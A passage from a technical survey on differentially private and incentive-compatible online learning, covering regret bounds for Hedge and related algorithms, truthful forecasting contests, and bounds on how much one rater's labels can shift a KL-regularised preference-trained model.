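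When a participant is fully patient, requiring exact honesty provably makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds in some problems. For example, a seller faces the same buyer every day for T days, and the buyer's value is always 0.5 or always 1. If a high bid led to higher prices later, a patient buyer would bid low, so a seller who requires exact honesty can't learn from the bids. A seller who charges 0.5 half the time and 1 the other half loses T/4 in revenue compared with the best fixed price, whichever value the buyer has, and no other fixed mixture of the two prices has a smaller worst-case loss.

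### Running totals with noise that grows slowly

A designer who wants privacy for the whole run can also get it without reducing η. Hedge and Follow the Perturbed Leader use the past only through running totals, so the designer can make the totals private and put no restrictions on how the learner uses them. Adding fresh Laplace noise to each total would take more noise than necessary, because the first report appears in all 10,000 totals and the noise would need an average size of 10,000/ε.

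Tree aggregation, which Dwork, Naor, Pitassi and Rothblum introduced in 2010, adds noise to the sums of blocks of rounds instead. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the running total at round 14 is the sum of three blocks, which cover rounds 1 to 8, 9 to 12, and 13 to 14. The learner adds noise to each block once and reuses the noisy sum in every total that includes that block. In a run of 10,000 rounds, a report falls into at most 14 blocks, and a total combines at most 13. Laplace noise with an average size of 14/ε per block is enough to protect one expert's score, and the noise in a running total then has a standard deviation of at most about 71/ε. For a million rounds, this bound rises only to about 123/ε. In general, the noise grows in proportion to a power of the logarithm of T (polylogarithmically).

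Agarwal and Singh built both Follow the Regularized Leader and Follow the Perturbed Leader on these noisy totals. For prediction with experts, the regret is on the order of

√(T ln N) + N ln N · ln²T / ε,

and the whole sequence of predictions is ε-differentially private. The factor N in the privacy term arises because one round contains N scores, any of which may change.

Earlier analyses counted the noise again in every round. Agarwal and Singh avoided this because, as Kalai and Vempala had pointed out, noise drawn once gives the same expected loss as fresh noise in each round when the losses are fixed in advance. The noise therefore adds to the distortion only once and does not change the movement term.

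With ten experts and ε = 1, the tree's regret bound is about 2,400 over 10,000 rounds and about 5,000 over a million. Hedge, with η small enough to give ε = 1 under advanced composition with δ = 10⁻⁶, has bounds of about 2,500 and 25,000. The tree is therefore worth its added complexity only on long runs.

### Learners that rarely switch

The factor N makes the tree unattractive when there are many experts. Newer algorithms avoid this factor by drawing a new expert less often. Hedge's probabilities hardly change from one round to the next, so a learner can usually keep its current expert. In the shrinking dartboard algorithm, by Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler, a learner whose expert has just lost ℓ keeps that expert with probability (1 − η)^ℓ and otherwise draws again. In any round, the learner uses each expert with the same probability as under ordinary multiplicative weights. Only the draws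 cause much privacy loss, and this algorithm makes far fewer of them.

A switch still reveals that the current expert has just incurred a loss. The 2023 algorithm by Asi and colleagues hides this by also switching at random times that are independent of the data. The algorithm's regret is on the order of √(T ln N) + T^(1/3) ln N / ε against an oblivious adversary, who fixes all the losses in advance. This rate requires ε ≤ 1 and δ > 0. With δ = 0, the rate is √T · ln N / ε.

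The regret rate improves to √(T ln N) + ln N / ε for stochastic inputs, where each round's losses are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. The learner changes its choice only in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, basing each new choice only on reports received since the previous change. Each report therefore influences only one choice, so a report from round 1 affects only rounds 2 and 3. This method would suit a large pool of raters whose tastes stay the same.

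In *Private Online Learning via Lazy Algorithms*, Asi, Koren and colleagues (2024) improved the oblivious rate to √(T ln N) + T^(1/3) ln N / ε^(2/3). In their algorithm, each round's losses affect the decision to switch only once, and the learner updates in batches. They also proved that no private algorithm that switches rarely can do much better.

The table shows, for ten experts, the value of ε below which the privacy term exceeds the ordinary learning term √(T ln N). The calculation omits constants, factors that depend on ln(1/δ), and, in the stochastic case, a factor of ln T.

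| Source and type of input | Privacy term | Larger below, T = 10,000 | Larger below, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Singh, oblivious | N ln N · ln²T / ε | ε = 13 | ε = 2.9 |
| Asi and colleagues (2023), oblivious | T^(1/3) ln N / ε | ε = 0.33 | ε = 0.15 |
| Asi and colleagues (2024), oblivious | T^(1/3) ln N / ε^(2/3) | ε = 0.19 | ε = 0.06 |
| Asi and colleagues (2023), stochastic | ln N / ε | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.0015 |

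Above such a threshold, privacy does not worsen the growth rate of regret, and researchers often call it free. But the constants omitted from the rate matter a great deal in a run of ordinary length. For the 2023 oblivious algorithm at ε = 1 and T = 10,000, the formula without constants gives a regret of about 200. The explicit theorem, with the recommended settings and δ at one in a million, gives about 4,800, which is worse than the 2,500 for Hedge with advanced composition.

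All these rates compare the learner with one expert followed throughout. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (Asi, Raman and Saha, 2025) lets the best expert change up to S times, as might happen when raters' tastes drift. The learning term then grows with √S, but for oblivious inputs the privacy term, which is the regret added by limiting each report's influence, grows with S. With ten changes in 10,000 rounds and ten experts, the privacy term is larger at nearly every ε up to 1.

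### Experts who are nearly always right

When the best expert's total loss L* is small, an ordinary learner can reduce its regret by raising η. A private learner can't safely do the same, because a higher η gives each report more influence.

*Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses* (Li and Ye, October 2026) gives the first private algorithm whose regret grows with √L* instead of √T, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm considers switching experts only when a noisy threshold test indicates that the current expert has accumulated enough loss. A good expert rarely reaches the threshold, so the algorithm makes few draws and can use a larger η for the same ε. The result holds against oblivious adversaries, for both δ = 0 and δ > 0.

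The algorithm is a theoretical advance but not yet practical. In the version with δ = 0, the settings in the proof keep η below ε/(5,040 ln T), which is about 0.00002 at ε = 1 and T = 10,000. At the end of the run, an expert who was always right would have at most 1.24 times the weight of one who was always wrong, so the learner would still be choosing almost at random.

### Inputs that respond to the learner

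An adaptive adversary chooses each round's losses after seeing the learner's earlier choices. Without privacy, this does not change the best achievable rate, and Hedge's regret is on the order of √(T ln N) whether or not the adversary is adaptive. A private learner that rarely switches experts is much more vulnerable, because the adversary can see which expert is in use and give that expert alone a loss of 1, as it can with a deterministic learner. Drawing an expert afresh in every round prevents this attack but reveals much more about past reports.

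Asi and colleagues proved in 2023 that this conflict is unavoidable when there are many experts. Their adversary uses a hidden table of people's data in which every entry is +1 or −1. Each column has two experts, one predicting +1 and the other −1. In each round the adversary picks a random person, and an expert loses if that person's entry in its column has the other sign. Once the learner has found the right expert for a column, the adversary makes both of that column's experts lose from then on, so the learner must move to another column. A learner with low regret would therefore reveal the signs of most of the columns that are all +1 or all −1, which earlier work had shown no sufficiently private algorithm can do.

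With at least 2T experts, the results are:

- With δ = 0 and ε of at most 0.1, regret grows in proportion to T.
- With δ of at most 1/T³ and ε of at most 1, regret is at least on the order of 1/(ε ln T)², or T if that is smaller.

The second result rules out learning when ε is below about 1/(√T ln T), but it still allows low regret at moderate ε. Older algorithms with a positive δ achieve regret on the order of √(T ln N · ln(1/δ)) / ε. Against adaptive adversaries, a tiny δ can therefore determine whether learning is possible, even though for a single decision it has almost no effect on anyone's incentives.

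Li and Ye raised the lower bound for a positive δ to the order of √T / (ε ln T), or T if that is smaller, under the same conditions. The new bound holds even when one expert never makes a mistake, a case in which a learner without privacy has a regret of only about ln N. For a million rounds and ε = 0.1, the 2023 formula gives less than 1 and the new one gives about 720, again without constants.

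The new bound follows from the old one. Any private learner can be modified so that it sees each round's losses only with probability q and sees zeros otherwise. This reduces its ε roughly in proportion to q and multiplies its regret by at most 1/q. If q is small enough, the 2023 theorem applies to the modified learner, so its regret must be proportional to T. The original learner's regret is then at least proportional to qT.

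These lower bounds don't apply to a learner with ten experts. It can add noise to each expert's total score over blocks of about N/ε rounds, run Hedge on the noisy totals, and draw a new expert every round. Each report enters only one block, and the new draws keep an adversary from targeting the current choice. The regret is on the order of √(N T ln N / ε), even against an adaptive adversary. Ignoring constants, that is about 480 over 10,000 rounds at ε = 1 and about 1,500 at ε = 0.1.

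Structure among the options can also lower regret. *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) studies learners that predict yes-or-no labels using a possibly infinite set of rules. The set's Littlestone dimension d is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some rule in the set is always right. If d is finite and one rule is always right, the private learner's mistakes grow only with ln T, even against an adaptive adversary. But the constant is doubly exponential in d, and even 2^(2^d) is about four billion at d = 5.

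### Whether raters who watch the model count as adaptive

Formally, an adversary is adaptive if later losses may depend on the learner's earlier choices. Raters who see a deployed model and change their reports in response fit this definition. Even honest raters can fit it, because in preference training they often compare answers written by the current model, so the learner's past choices affect the questions they get. An organised group could mark down whichever version the developer has just released, which is the attack that defeats a learner that rarely switches.

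But the lower bounds assume an adversary far more powerful than any rater. The adversary sets every expert's loss in every round, sees every choice the learner makes, and wants the learner to do badly, while a rater supplies one report among many and wants a particular kind of model. The proofs also require at least 20,000 options for a run of 10,000 rounds, and a developer choosing among versions of a model will usually have far fewer. If the developer collects all the labels before releasing anything, raters have nothing to react to, and the rates for oblivious adversaries apply.

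It is safest to treat raters as adaptive when setting the privacy guarantee, and to treat regret rates that assume oblivious adversaries as optimistic. The 2023 and 2024 algorithms make this easier because they remain private against adaptive adversaries, and only their regret bounds assume oblivious ones. If a developer wrongly assumes that raters don't react, the model may be worse than expected, but the limit on what a rater can gain from one false report still holds.

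The developer can also restrict what raters see. Huang and colleagues assume that bidders learn the outcomes of only the auctions they took part in, and their proof depends on this. A bidder's lie can then affect other bidders only through the seller's later prices, which the tree method protects. For a public model, the equivalent would be hiding which version is in use, but users might work that out anyway.

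### Learning from one rating at a time

Privacy increases regret more under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the score of the option it chose. In *Achieving Privacy in the Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2017) showed that EXP3, the standard bandit version of Hedge, is already differentially private, but that the information it leaks grows in proportion to T. Tossou and Dimitrakakis, and independently Agarwal and Singh, reduced the leak by adding noise to every rating. For N options, the regret is on the order of √(NT)/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

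Asi, Raman and Talwar (2025), in *Faster Rates for Private Adversarial Bandits*, improved this to √(NT/ε) + 1/ε for oblivious adversaries. Their learner keeps the same option for a batch of about 1/ε rounds and adds noise once, to the batch's average loss. At ε = 0.1, a batch has ten rounds and one rating can change the average by at most 0.1, so Laplace noise with an average size of 1 is enough. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, the new formula gives about 1,000, compared with 4,800 for the old one and about 320 without privacy. Privacy multiplies the main term here by 1/√ε, however long the run, whereas in the full-information rates for a positive δ it adds a separate term that becomes relatively small on long runs.

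The lower bounds for adaptive adversaries also apply to bandits, and Asi and colleagues left open which rates are achievable against such adversaries. Tossou and Dimitrakakis had reported regret of order T^(2/3) in that setting, but Asi and colleagues could not verify a T^(2/3) bound from the same paper.

They also gave the first private algorithms for bandits with expert advice, in which experts recommend options and the learner sees only the loss from the option it picks. Their definition of privacy protects the losses but treats the experts' recommendations as public. It therefore limits what someone can gain by misreporting a loss, but not what an expert can gain by misreporting a recommendation.

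## When forecasters' reports stay close to their beliefs

The regret bounds so far compare the learner with the best expert's reports. If the experts misreport their beliefs, a learner can satisfy such a bound and still predict badly. Suppose it rains on 70% of days, and every forecaster believes the chance is 70% but reports 100%. A learner that follows these reports has an average quadratic loss of 0.30 a day, or about 3,000 over 10,000 days. Every expert has the same loss, so the learner's regret is zero. Honest forecasts would have had an average loss of 0.21 a day, or about 2,100 in total.

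Belief regret compares the learner's loss with the loss the best expert's true beliefs would have produced, so it includes the missing 900. To keep belief regret low, the learner needs an algorithm that gives experts a reason to report close to their beliefs.

### A small gain can come from a large lie

A mechanism can be ε-truthful without keeping reports near beliefs. Frongillo and colleagues point out that a designer can make any mechanism ε-truthful by mixing it with a uniform random draw. In their contest between Alice, Bob and Charlie, described earlier, Alice can't win with her honest forecast of 50% but wins half the time if she reports 0 or 1. If the organiser runs this contest only 2% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random, Alice wins 32.7% of the time with her honest forecast and 33.7% with a report of 1. Her gain from lying falls from 0.5 to 0.01, but her best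 report is still 0 or 1.

The mixture is differentially private, with ε of about 0.06, because each contestant's chance always lies between 32.7% and 34.7%. A small privacy parameter therefore doesn't guarantee accurate reports.

Frongillo and colleagues use a stronger property, γ-close reporting, which they call γ-approximate truthfulness. A mechanism has this property if every report that differs from the forecaster's belief by more than γ on any event is strictly dominated. A report is strictly dominated if some other report gives the forecaster a strictly higher chance of winning, whatever the others report. A forecaster who avoids dominated reports therefore stays within γ of their belief on every event. The guarantee doesn't require forecasters to find their best report or predict what their rivals will do.

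### Scores that reward honesty

The argument starts from the quadratic score, 1 − (y − r)², which is 1 minus the quadratic loss. Here r is the report and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecaster with belief p, the expected score of a report r is

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r = p, so the quadratic loss is proper. A report 0.1 away from the forecaster's belief worsens the expected score by 0.01, and one 0.3 away worsens it by 0.09.

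If a forecaster's chance of selection were a linear function of their score, maximising one would maximise the other, and honest reporting would be best. A contest for the highest score is far from linear, since a slightly better score usually doesn't affect who wins but occasionally decides it. Hedge is between these two cases, and a smaller η brings it closer to linear.

In the contest with Alice, Bob and Charlie, Hedge with η = 1 selects Alice 35.2% of the time if she reports her true belief, more often than either rival, and 30.7% of the time if she reports 1. But at η = 5 the figures are 22.8% and 25.7%, so she again does better by exaggerating.

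### The proof for Hedge

Suppose everything is fixed except one forecaster's report on one event. Let π be the forecaster's chance of selection in some later round. Under Hedge, π rises with the forecaster's score at a rate of η · π(1 − π). This rate can depend on whether the event happens, because the outcome also changes the rivals' scores. Let k₁ be the value of π(1 − π) if the event happens and k₀ its value if it doesn't.

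1. Raising the report r increases the score at a rate of 2(1 − r) if the event happens and lowers it at a rate of 2r if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected chance therefore rises with r as long as p · k₁ · (1 − r) is greater than (1 − p) · k₀ · r.
2. If k₁ and k₀ were equal, this condition would hold exactly when r is below p, so honesty would be best.
3. The outcome changes each forecaster's total score by at most 1. Frongillo and colleagues show that k₁ and k₀ therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(3η).
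4. For small η this factor is close to 1, and the best report is within 4η of the belief.

The same limit holds whatever happens in the other events, so it still holds when the forecaster averages over them. It also holds for every later round. Reports further than 4η from a forecaster's belief are therefore dominated whether the forecaster cares about the next round, the last round or any weighted mixture of future rounds.

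The published proof uses a curvature constant α to show that the expected chance has a single peak. The paper gives α as 2 in one place and 1/2 in another. Direct calculation gives 1, because α is the smallest possible value of 1/|1 − 2π|. The error doesn't affect the result, because with α = 1 the proof works for any η below 1/3, and the paper states the 4η bound only for η below 1/4.

A calculation with odds gives a tighter limit. The outcome changes the forecaster's odds of selection by a factor of at most e^(2η), and π(1 − π) changes by at most the same factor. By step 1, the odds of the event implied by the best report are within a factor of e^(2η) of those implied by the belief. The best report therefore lies within tanh(η/2) of the belief, or about η/2. The expected chance of selection rises steadily with the report below this range and falls steadily above it, so all reports outside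 the range are dominated.

In an example adapted from Freeman and colleagues, one expert believes that an event has a probability of 0.5, and nine rivals all report 0. If the event happens, the rivals lose weight and the expert's score matters more, so the expert should report more than 0.5. Under Hedge with η = 0.043 and equal starting weights, the best report is 0.509. The published limit allows reports up to 0.67, and the tighter one up to 0.52. Reporting 0.509 instead of 0.5 raises the expert's chance of selection in the next round by about 0.0000003.

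### How strong the incentive is

Hedge, unlike the plain ε bound, gives forecasters a positive reason to be accurate, but that reason is weak for any single forecast. A report that differs from the best one by d lowers the forecaster's chance of selection in a later round, π, by about η · π(1 − π) · d². With η = 0.043 and π = 10%, an error of 0.3 on one event lowers that chance by 0.00035 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the forecaster loses about 3.5 selections out of an expected 1,000 or so.

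Habitual misreporting reduces an expert's chance of selection much more than a single misreport does. An expert whose reports differ from their beliefs by 0.3 on every event loses an average of 0.09 points per event, or 90 points over 1,000 events. Their odds of selection are then about 2% of what they would have been with honest reports. The incentive is therefore strong enough to discourage habitual exaggeration, but an expert with any outside reason to shade one particular forecast can do so with little effect on their odds.

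Frongillo and colleagues also raise the concern that, because Hedge isn't exactly truthful, forecasters may spend time modelling their rivals instead of improving their predictions. They suggest that a designer could choose a smaller η to make strategising less worthwhile, but they leave open how small it must be to stop it altogether.

### From close reports to low belief regret

If reports lie within γ of beliefs, each expert's quadratic loss in a round differs from the loss of their belief by at most 2γ. Belief regret is therefore at most the ordinary regret plus 2γT. Frongillo and colleagues combine γ = 4η with a standard regret bound of ln(N)/η + 2ηT to get

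belief regret ≤ ln(N)/η + 10ηT.

Setting η to √(ln N / (10T)) makes the two terms equal, which gives at most

2√(10 T ln N).

This bound grows at the same rate as a learner's regret when the experts are honest, but its constant is much larger. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 960, compared with 107 when the experts are honest.

Most of that difference comes from loose constants. With γ = η/2 and the regret bound used earlier, ln(N)/η + ηT/8, belief regret is at most ln(N)/η + 9ηT/8. The best η is then a third of the usual one, or 0.0143 in the example. This gives a bound of 322, exactly three times the bound for honest experts.

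Even this bound allows for the worst case, in which every small misreport turns out to be in the wrong direction. If an expert's beliefs are the true probabilities, a misreport of γ increases the expert's loss by only γ² on average. At the usual η of 0.043, such misreports add at most about 5 to the learner's expected regret against that expert over the whole run.

These bounds measure the learner's performance by the reports it follows. A learner who wants to employ the best forecaster might prefer to be judged by the beliefs of the experts it picks. Frongillo and colleagues' bound for beliefs is less than twice as large as the one for reports.

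### Picking one winner

The same property helps an organiser choose one forecaster after a fixed number of events. Frongillo and colleagues define a forecaster's accuracy as 1 minus the average squared distance between their beliefs and the true probabilities. A forecaster is ε-optimal if their accuracy is within ε of the best. In this result, δ is the chance of failure, and neither ε nor δ is a privacy parameter.

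Hedge with η = ε/40 selects an ε-optimal forecaster with probability at least 1 − δ if there are at least

200 ln(2N/δ)/ε²

events. The proof divides the margin ε into five equal parts. Misreporting can use up two of them, one for the best forecaster and one for an inferior rival. Luck in the outcomes can use up two more. The last part allows for Hedge's own random choice, which sometimes picks a forecaster slightly below the top score.

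Every mechanism needs at least on the order of ln(N)/ε² events, even if it knows everyone's true beliefs. In this sense, strategic behaviour does not increase the number of events needed, ignoring constant factors. The table gives numbers of events that are sufficient for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. It includes Event Lotteries Forecasting (ELF), an exactly truthful mechanism by Witkowski and colleagues. ELF awards one point per event by a lottery weighted towards better scores, and selects the forecaster with the most points.

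| Method | 10 forecasters | 442 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if everyone is honest | 1,060 | 1,817 |
| Hedge, published bound | 120,000 | 196,000 |
| Hedge, with the tighter limit on misreporting | 10,800 | 17,600 |
| ELF | 95,000 | 8,000,000 |

The third row uses the same proof with η = ε/6 and divides the margin more efficiently. It requires 18 ln(2N/δ)/ε² events. The ELF row uses the bound that Frongillo and colleagues derive in their appendix.

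The right-hand column matches Kaggle's 2017 March Mania contest, which had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events. That many events is enough for the guarantee only if everyone is honest. A margin of 0.1 is also coarse, because a forecaster whose beliefs always miss the true probability by 0.32 still has an accuracy of 0.9. For a contest of this size, the theorem is a reason to prefer Hedge to picking the top scorer, but it doesn't guarantee a good winner.

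ELF needs so many events because its lottery is noisy. With 442 forecasters, a forecaster who is always right while all the others are always wrong wins each point with probability 2/442, and each rival wins it with probability just under 1/442. After a few hundred events, at least one rival will probably have more points by luck.

### Adding noise to the scores

Frongillo and colleagues prove a similar result for a mechanism that adds Laplace noise to each forecaster's total score and picks the forecaster with the highest noisy score. With noise of scale 4/γ, every report further than γ from the forecaster's belief is dominated. If the scale is 1/η, as in the earlier section on Follow the Perturbed Leader, γ is again 4η. For γ up to ε/14, the mechanism needs at most 28 ln(2N/δ)/(εγ) events. This bound is smallest at γ = ε/14, where it equals 392 ln(2N/δ)/ε², about twice the published figure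 for Hedge.

The proof has the same structure. The density of the noise at the threshold for winning determines how much a slightly better score helps. One event's outcome moves the threshold by at most 2, so it changes this density by a factor of at most e^(2η). The calculation with odds therefore gives the tighter limit of tanh(η/2) here too.

Gaussian noise breaks this step because of its thin tails. A forecaster who is far behind cares mostly about the outcome that would hurt the leader. Suppose the noise in the gap between two forecasters' totals has a standard deviation of 25, and one of them trails by 1,000 points. The leader has reported 0 on the next event. The trailing forecaster believes the event has a 50% chance, but their best report is about 0.955. This lie barely changes their chance of winning, which is negligible either way, but it rules out a uniform limit on γ.

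### What forecasters and events must be like

All of this requires an outcome to score reports against, and raters' preferences have no such outcome. A developer can weight raters by their accuracy on questions with known answers, but on matters of taste only the limits on each rater's influence apply.

Forecasters must also care only about being selected in future rounds. They can be impatient or have inconsistent preferences over those rounds, but they must not care what the learner predicts today. A forecaster with a financial stake in today's prediction may accept a small loss of future influence to change it.

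The theorem also assumes that a forecaster's beliefs are fixed and that the forecaster treats events as independent. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts*, by Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, explains what can go wrong without these assumptions. Suppose you believe that your only rival is either excellent or hopeless, and that the first event will show which. The rival has forecast rain, and you think the chance of rain is 50%. If it rains, the rival is excellent and will beat you whatever you report. If it stays dry, you have a real chance of winning, so you have an incentive to report less than 50% to improve your score in that case.

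*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the independence assumption. Each event can depend strongly on a block of at most b events, including itself, while all the events outside the block can together shift its probability by less than c. In an election, for example, races in the same state might form a block, and the national mood would account for c. Under Hedge, reports then stay within 4bη + c of beliefs if η is below 1/(4b). If c is at most ε/20, 400b² ln(8N/δ)/ε² events are enough to find an ε-optimal forecaster.

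Correlation therefore greatly increases the number of events needed. For ten forecasters, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this formula gives 295,000 events when b = 1 and 29.5 million when b = 10.

If the correlation is too widespread, no number of events is enough. In one of the 2023 paper's examples, someone secretly picks a coin that lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time and uses it for every event. Beforehand, each event has a 50% chance, so a forecaster who always reports 50% is perfectly accurate. But suppose one rival always reports 25% and another 75%. Every toss depends on the same choice of coin, so whichever rival matches that coin will almost certainly score better over many tosses.

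The theorem assumes that the rivals' reports are fixed in advance. Frongillo and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to rivals who react to what they have seen, but dominance, taken literally, fails in that case. A rival could plan to forecast badly on purpose for the rest of the run if you report 0.9 on the first event, and to forecast well otherwise. Then 0.9 is an excellent report even if you believe 0.5, so it is no longer true that 0.9 is worse whatever the rivals do. An extension would first have to rule out such plans, perhaps by working backwards from the last round, as Huh and Kandasamy did.

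### What exact truthfulness costs

Roughgarden and Schrijvers used a proper loss and a standard multiplicative update to get exactly honest reports from experts who want a high absolute weight. Freeman and colleagues did the same for experts who want a high share of the total weight, with regret of at most 2√(T ln N), but only if those experts don't consider rounds beyond the next one.

Komiyama and colleagues gave the first algorithm with low regret that is exactly truthful for experts who care about any future round. Before each round, it goes back over all past events and holds a new lottery for each one:

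1. It draws one expert at random as the candidate for that event.
2. It gives the candidate a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4, where the loss is the candidate's loss on that event. Nobody else can receive a point for the event.

The learner then follows the expert with the fewest penalty points and breaks ties at random. This is a form of Follow the Perturbed Leader, since each expert's count reflects their total loss plus noise from the lotteries.

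Honesty is strictly best because only the candidate can receive a point. If you are the candidate, your rivals get no point from that event whether or not it happens. How much a point would hurt you therefore depends only on the other events, which you believe are independent of this one. So you want to minimize your probability of getting a point, and under a proper loss you do that by reporting your true belief.

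Each lottery uses the loss of only one of the N experts, so the algorithm learns slowly when N is large. Its regret is on the order of √(TN) · ln T, compared with √(T ln N) for Hedge. Letting every expert draw a point for every event would remove the factor √N if everyone were honest, but Komiyama and colleagues prove that this version isn't truthful, even with two experts and two rounds. Your rival's chance of a point then depends on the same outcome as yours, so your point matters more under one outcome than under the other.

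The table compares the growth rates for a million rounds, without constants or the factor of ln T.

| | Rate | N = 10 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, reports close to beliefs | √(T ln N) | 1,517 | 2,628 |
| Exact honesty, all reports seen | √(TN) | 3,162 | 31,623 |
| Exact honesty, only the selected report seen | T^(2/3) N^(1/3) | 21,544 | 100,000 |

When the learner sees all reports, requiring exact honesty multiplies the rate by about 2 for ten experts and by about 12 for 1,000. These figures omit a factor of ln T, which would multiply the rate by about another 14, but Komiyama and colleagues think this factor comes from their proof method rather than the algorithm.

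Known constants widen the gap. For ten experts and a million rounds, one term in their regret bound, 16√(TN ln N), is about 77,000, while the published belief-regret bound for Hedge is about 9,600. For 1,000 experts, the same term exceeds the number of rounds, so their bound guarantees nothing, while the bound for Hedge is about 16,600.

Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that every exactly truthful algorithm for far-sighted experts must have regret at least on the order of √(TN), but they have not proved it, so a better algorithm might still remove most of the extra regret. With the exactly truthful algorithms known so far, a designer with many experts must accept much higher regret to eliminate misreports that Hedge already keeps very small.

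With exact truthfulness, experts have no reason to study the algorithm or their rivals. The lottery method also works directly for events with more than two possible outcomes, whereas Frongillo and colleagues proved their results only for yes-or-no events. These practical advantages could justify the extra regret when there are few experts and the run is very long.

The bottom row of the table describes an agency that hires one forecaster for each event and sees only that forecaster's report. Komiyama and colleagues adapt their algorithm to this setting by randomly setting aside a fraction (N/T)^(1/3) of the rounds, where N is the number of experts and T is the number of rounds. In those rounds, the algorithm picks an expert uniformly at random and collects data for the lotteries. With ten experts and a million rounds, the fraction is about 2%. If the experts were honest, regret on the order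 of √(TN) would be achievable in this setting.

Exact honesty may not require this slower rate. In *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) proved a lower bound for an earlier algorithm by Freeman and colleagues for the same setting, which is exactly truthful for experts who care only about the next round. Its regret is at least on the order of T^(2/3), however the designer tunes it. In their two-expert example, the expert who is better overall loses every one of the first 1% of rounds. The algorithm then rarely picks that expert, so its estimates of that expert's loss become very noisy. More random exploration reduces the noise but wastes more rounds on the worse expert, and slower updating delays its return to the better expert. Mortazavi and colleagues leave open whether another truthful algorithm could avoid this trade-off.

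An agency can avoid the slower rate by hiring a second forecaster at random for each event and using that forecaster's report only for the lotteries. Komiyama and colleagues show that regret then returns to the order of √(TN) · ln T, though the agency pays twice the fees.

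## How far one rater can move a preference-trained model

A developer can't score raters' preferences against outcomes, but can limit how much each rater's labels change the model. Standard preference training already does this to some extent, because the model it would ideally produce chooses responses at random, with probabilities of the same form as in the exponential mechanism.

### The ideal policy is an exponential mechanism

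In RLHF, the developer fits a reward function r to D labels, each of which records which of two answers a rater preferred. The usual basis for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer a′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(a′)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The developer then trains the language model, which researchers call the policy, to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model. The reference is usually the same model before preference training, and staying near it makes the policy less likely to exploit errors in the reward function. The policy maximises

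expected reward − β · (KL divergence from the reference model).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward function but aims at the same solution.

For a given prompt, let π₀(a) be the probability that the reference model gives answer a. The policy that maximises the objective exactly gives answer a with probability proportional to

π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

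This is the exponential mechanism with the reward as the score, except that the answers start from their reference probabilities instead of equal weights. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, prove that the unequal start does not weaken the guarantee. If one label can change the reward of any answer by at most Δ, a single response sampled from the policy is differentially private with

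ε = 2Δ/β.

The proof is the same as for the exponential mechanism, because the reference probabilities don't depend on the labels and so cancel. As with Hedge, the odds of any event also change by a factor of at most e^ε. A rater whose utility runs from 0 to 1 can therefore gain at most tanh(ε/4) from a false label, about half of what the general bound allows.

Suppose the reference model gives three answers with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, their rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and β = 0.1. The policy then gives them with probabilities of 40%, 39% and 21%. If a false label raises the third answer's reward by 0.01, its probability rises from 21.1% to 22.8%, a factor of 1.08. With Δ = 0.01, the theorem's upper bound is a factor of 1.22.

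A larger β makes the policy more stable but less responsive to what raters want. The policy's expected reward is at most β · ln(1/π₀(a*)) below that of the best answer a*, because a policy that always gave a* would have a KL divergence of ln(1/π₀(a*)) from the reference model π₀. If the reference model gives the best answer 1% of the time, the shortfall is at most 0.46 at β = 0.1. At β = 1 the bound is 4.6, which is useless when rewards run from −1 to 1, because the shortfall can't exceed 2 anyway.

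The guarantee also requires a reference model that doesn't depend on the labels in question. Some developers train in several rounds and use each round's model as the reference for the next. A label from the first round then affects the second round's reference model, and the single-round theorem doesn't cover that effect.

### How much one label can change the reward

Zhang and colleagues find Δ for a linear reward function, which is a weighted sum of d numbers, called features, that describe an answer. The features might measure an answer's length or how cautious it is, but in practice they usually come from inside a language model. Zhang and colleagues scale each feature vector to have a Euclidean length of at most 1 and assume that the weight vector has a Euclidean length of at most B, so rewards lie between −B and B.

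One label matters less when many other labels carry information about the same features. A constant k₁ describes how well the data cover the features. In every direction of the feature space, the squared differences between the compared answers must add up to at least D/(k₁d). If these differences have an average squared length of 1 and spread evenly over all d directions, the sum in each direction is D/d and k₁ is 1. If the smallest sum is half that, k₁ is 2.

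With these definitions, Zhang and colleagues give a label-level bound of

ε = (2 + 2e^(2B)) · k₁d / (Dβ).

The factor e^(2B) accounts for comparisons on which raters nearly always agree. Labels on these comparisons give little information about the size of the reward gap, so a single dissenting label can change the estimate more. For B = 1, d = 10, k₁ = 1, D = 100,000 and β = 0.1, the bound is about 0.017 per label, so by the general formula tanh(ε/2), a rater who changes one label can gain at most about 0.008.

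The published constant is too small. The proof assumes that two feature vectors differ by at most 1, although two vectors of length 1 can differ by 2, and the final formula omits the factor of 2 in ε = 2Δ/β. A direct calculation for one reversed label gives 0.038 instead of 0.017. But the tighter limit for this kind of policy, tanh(ε/4), gives a possible gain of 0.0095, so the conclusion for one label hardly changes.

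### From one label to one rater

Professional raters submit many labels, and a rater with 500 labels has an ε of about 8.4, which would allow them to gain more than 99.9% of everything at stake. The table divides the same 100,000 labels equally among different numbers of raters, using the published constant. The corrected calculation would raise the figures in the last column by at most 0.06.

| Labels per rater | Number of raters | ε for one rater | Most a rater could gain |
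|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
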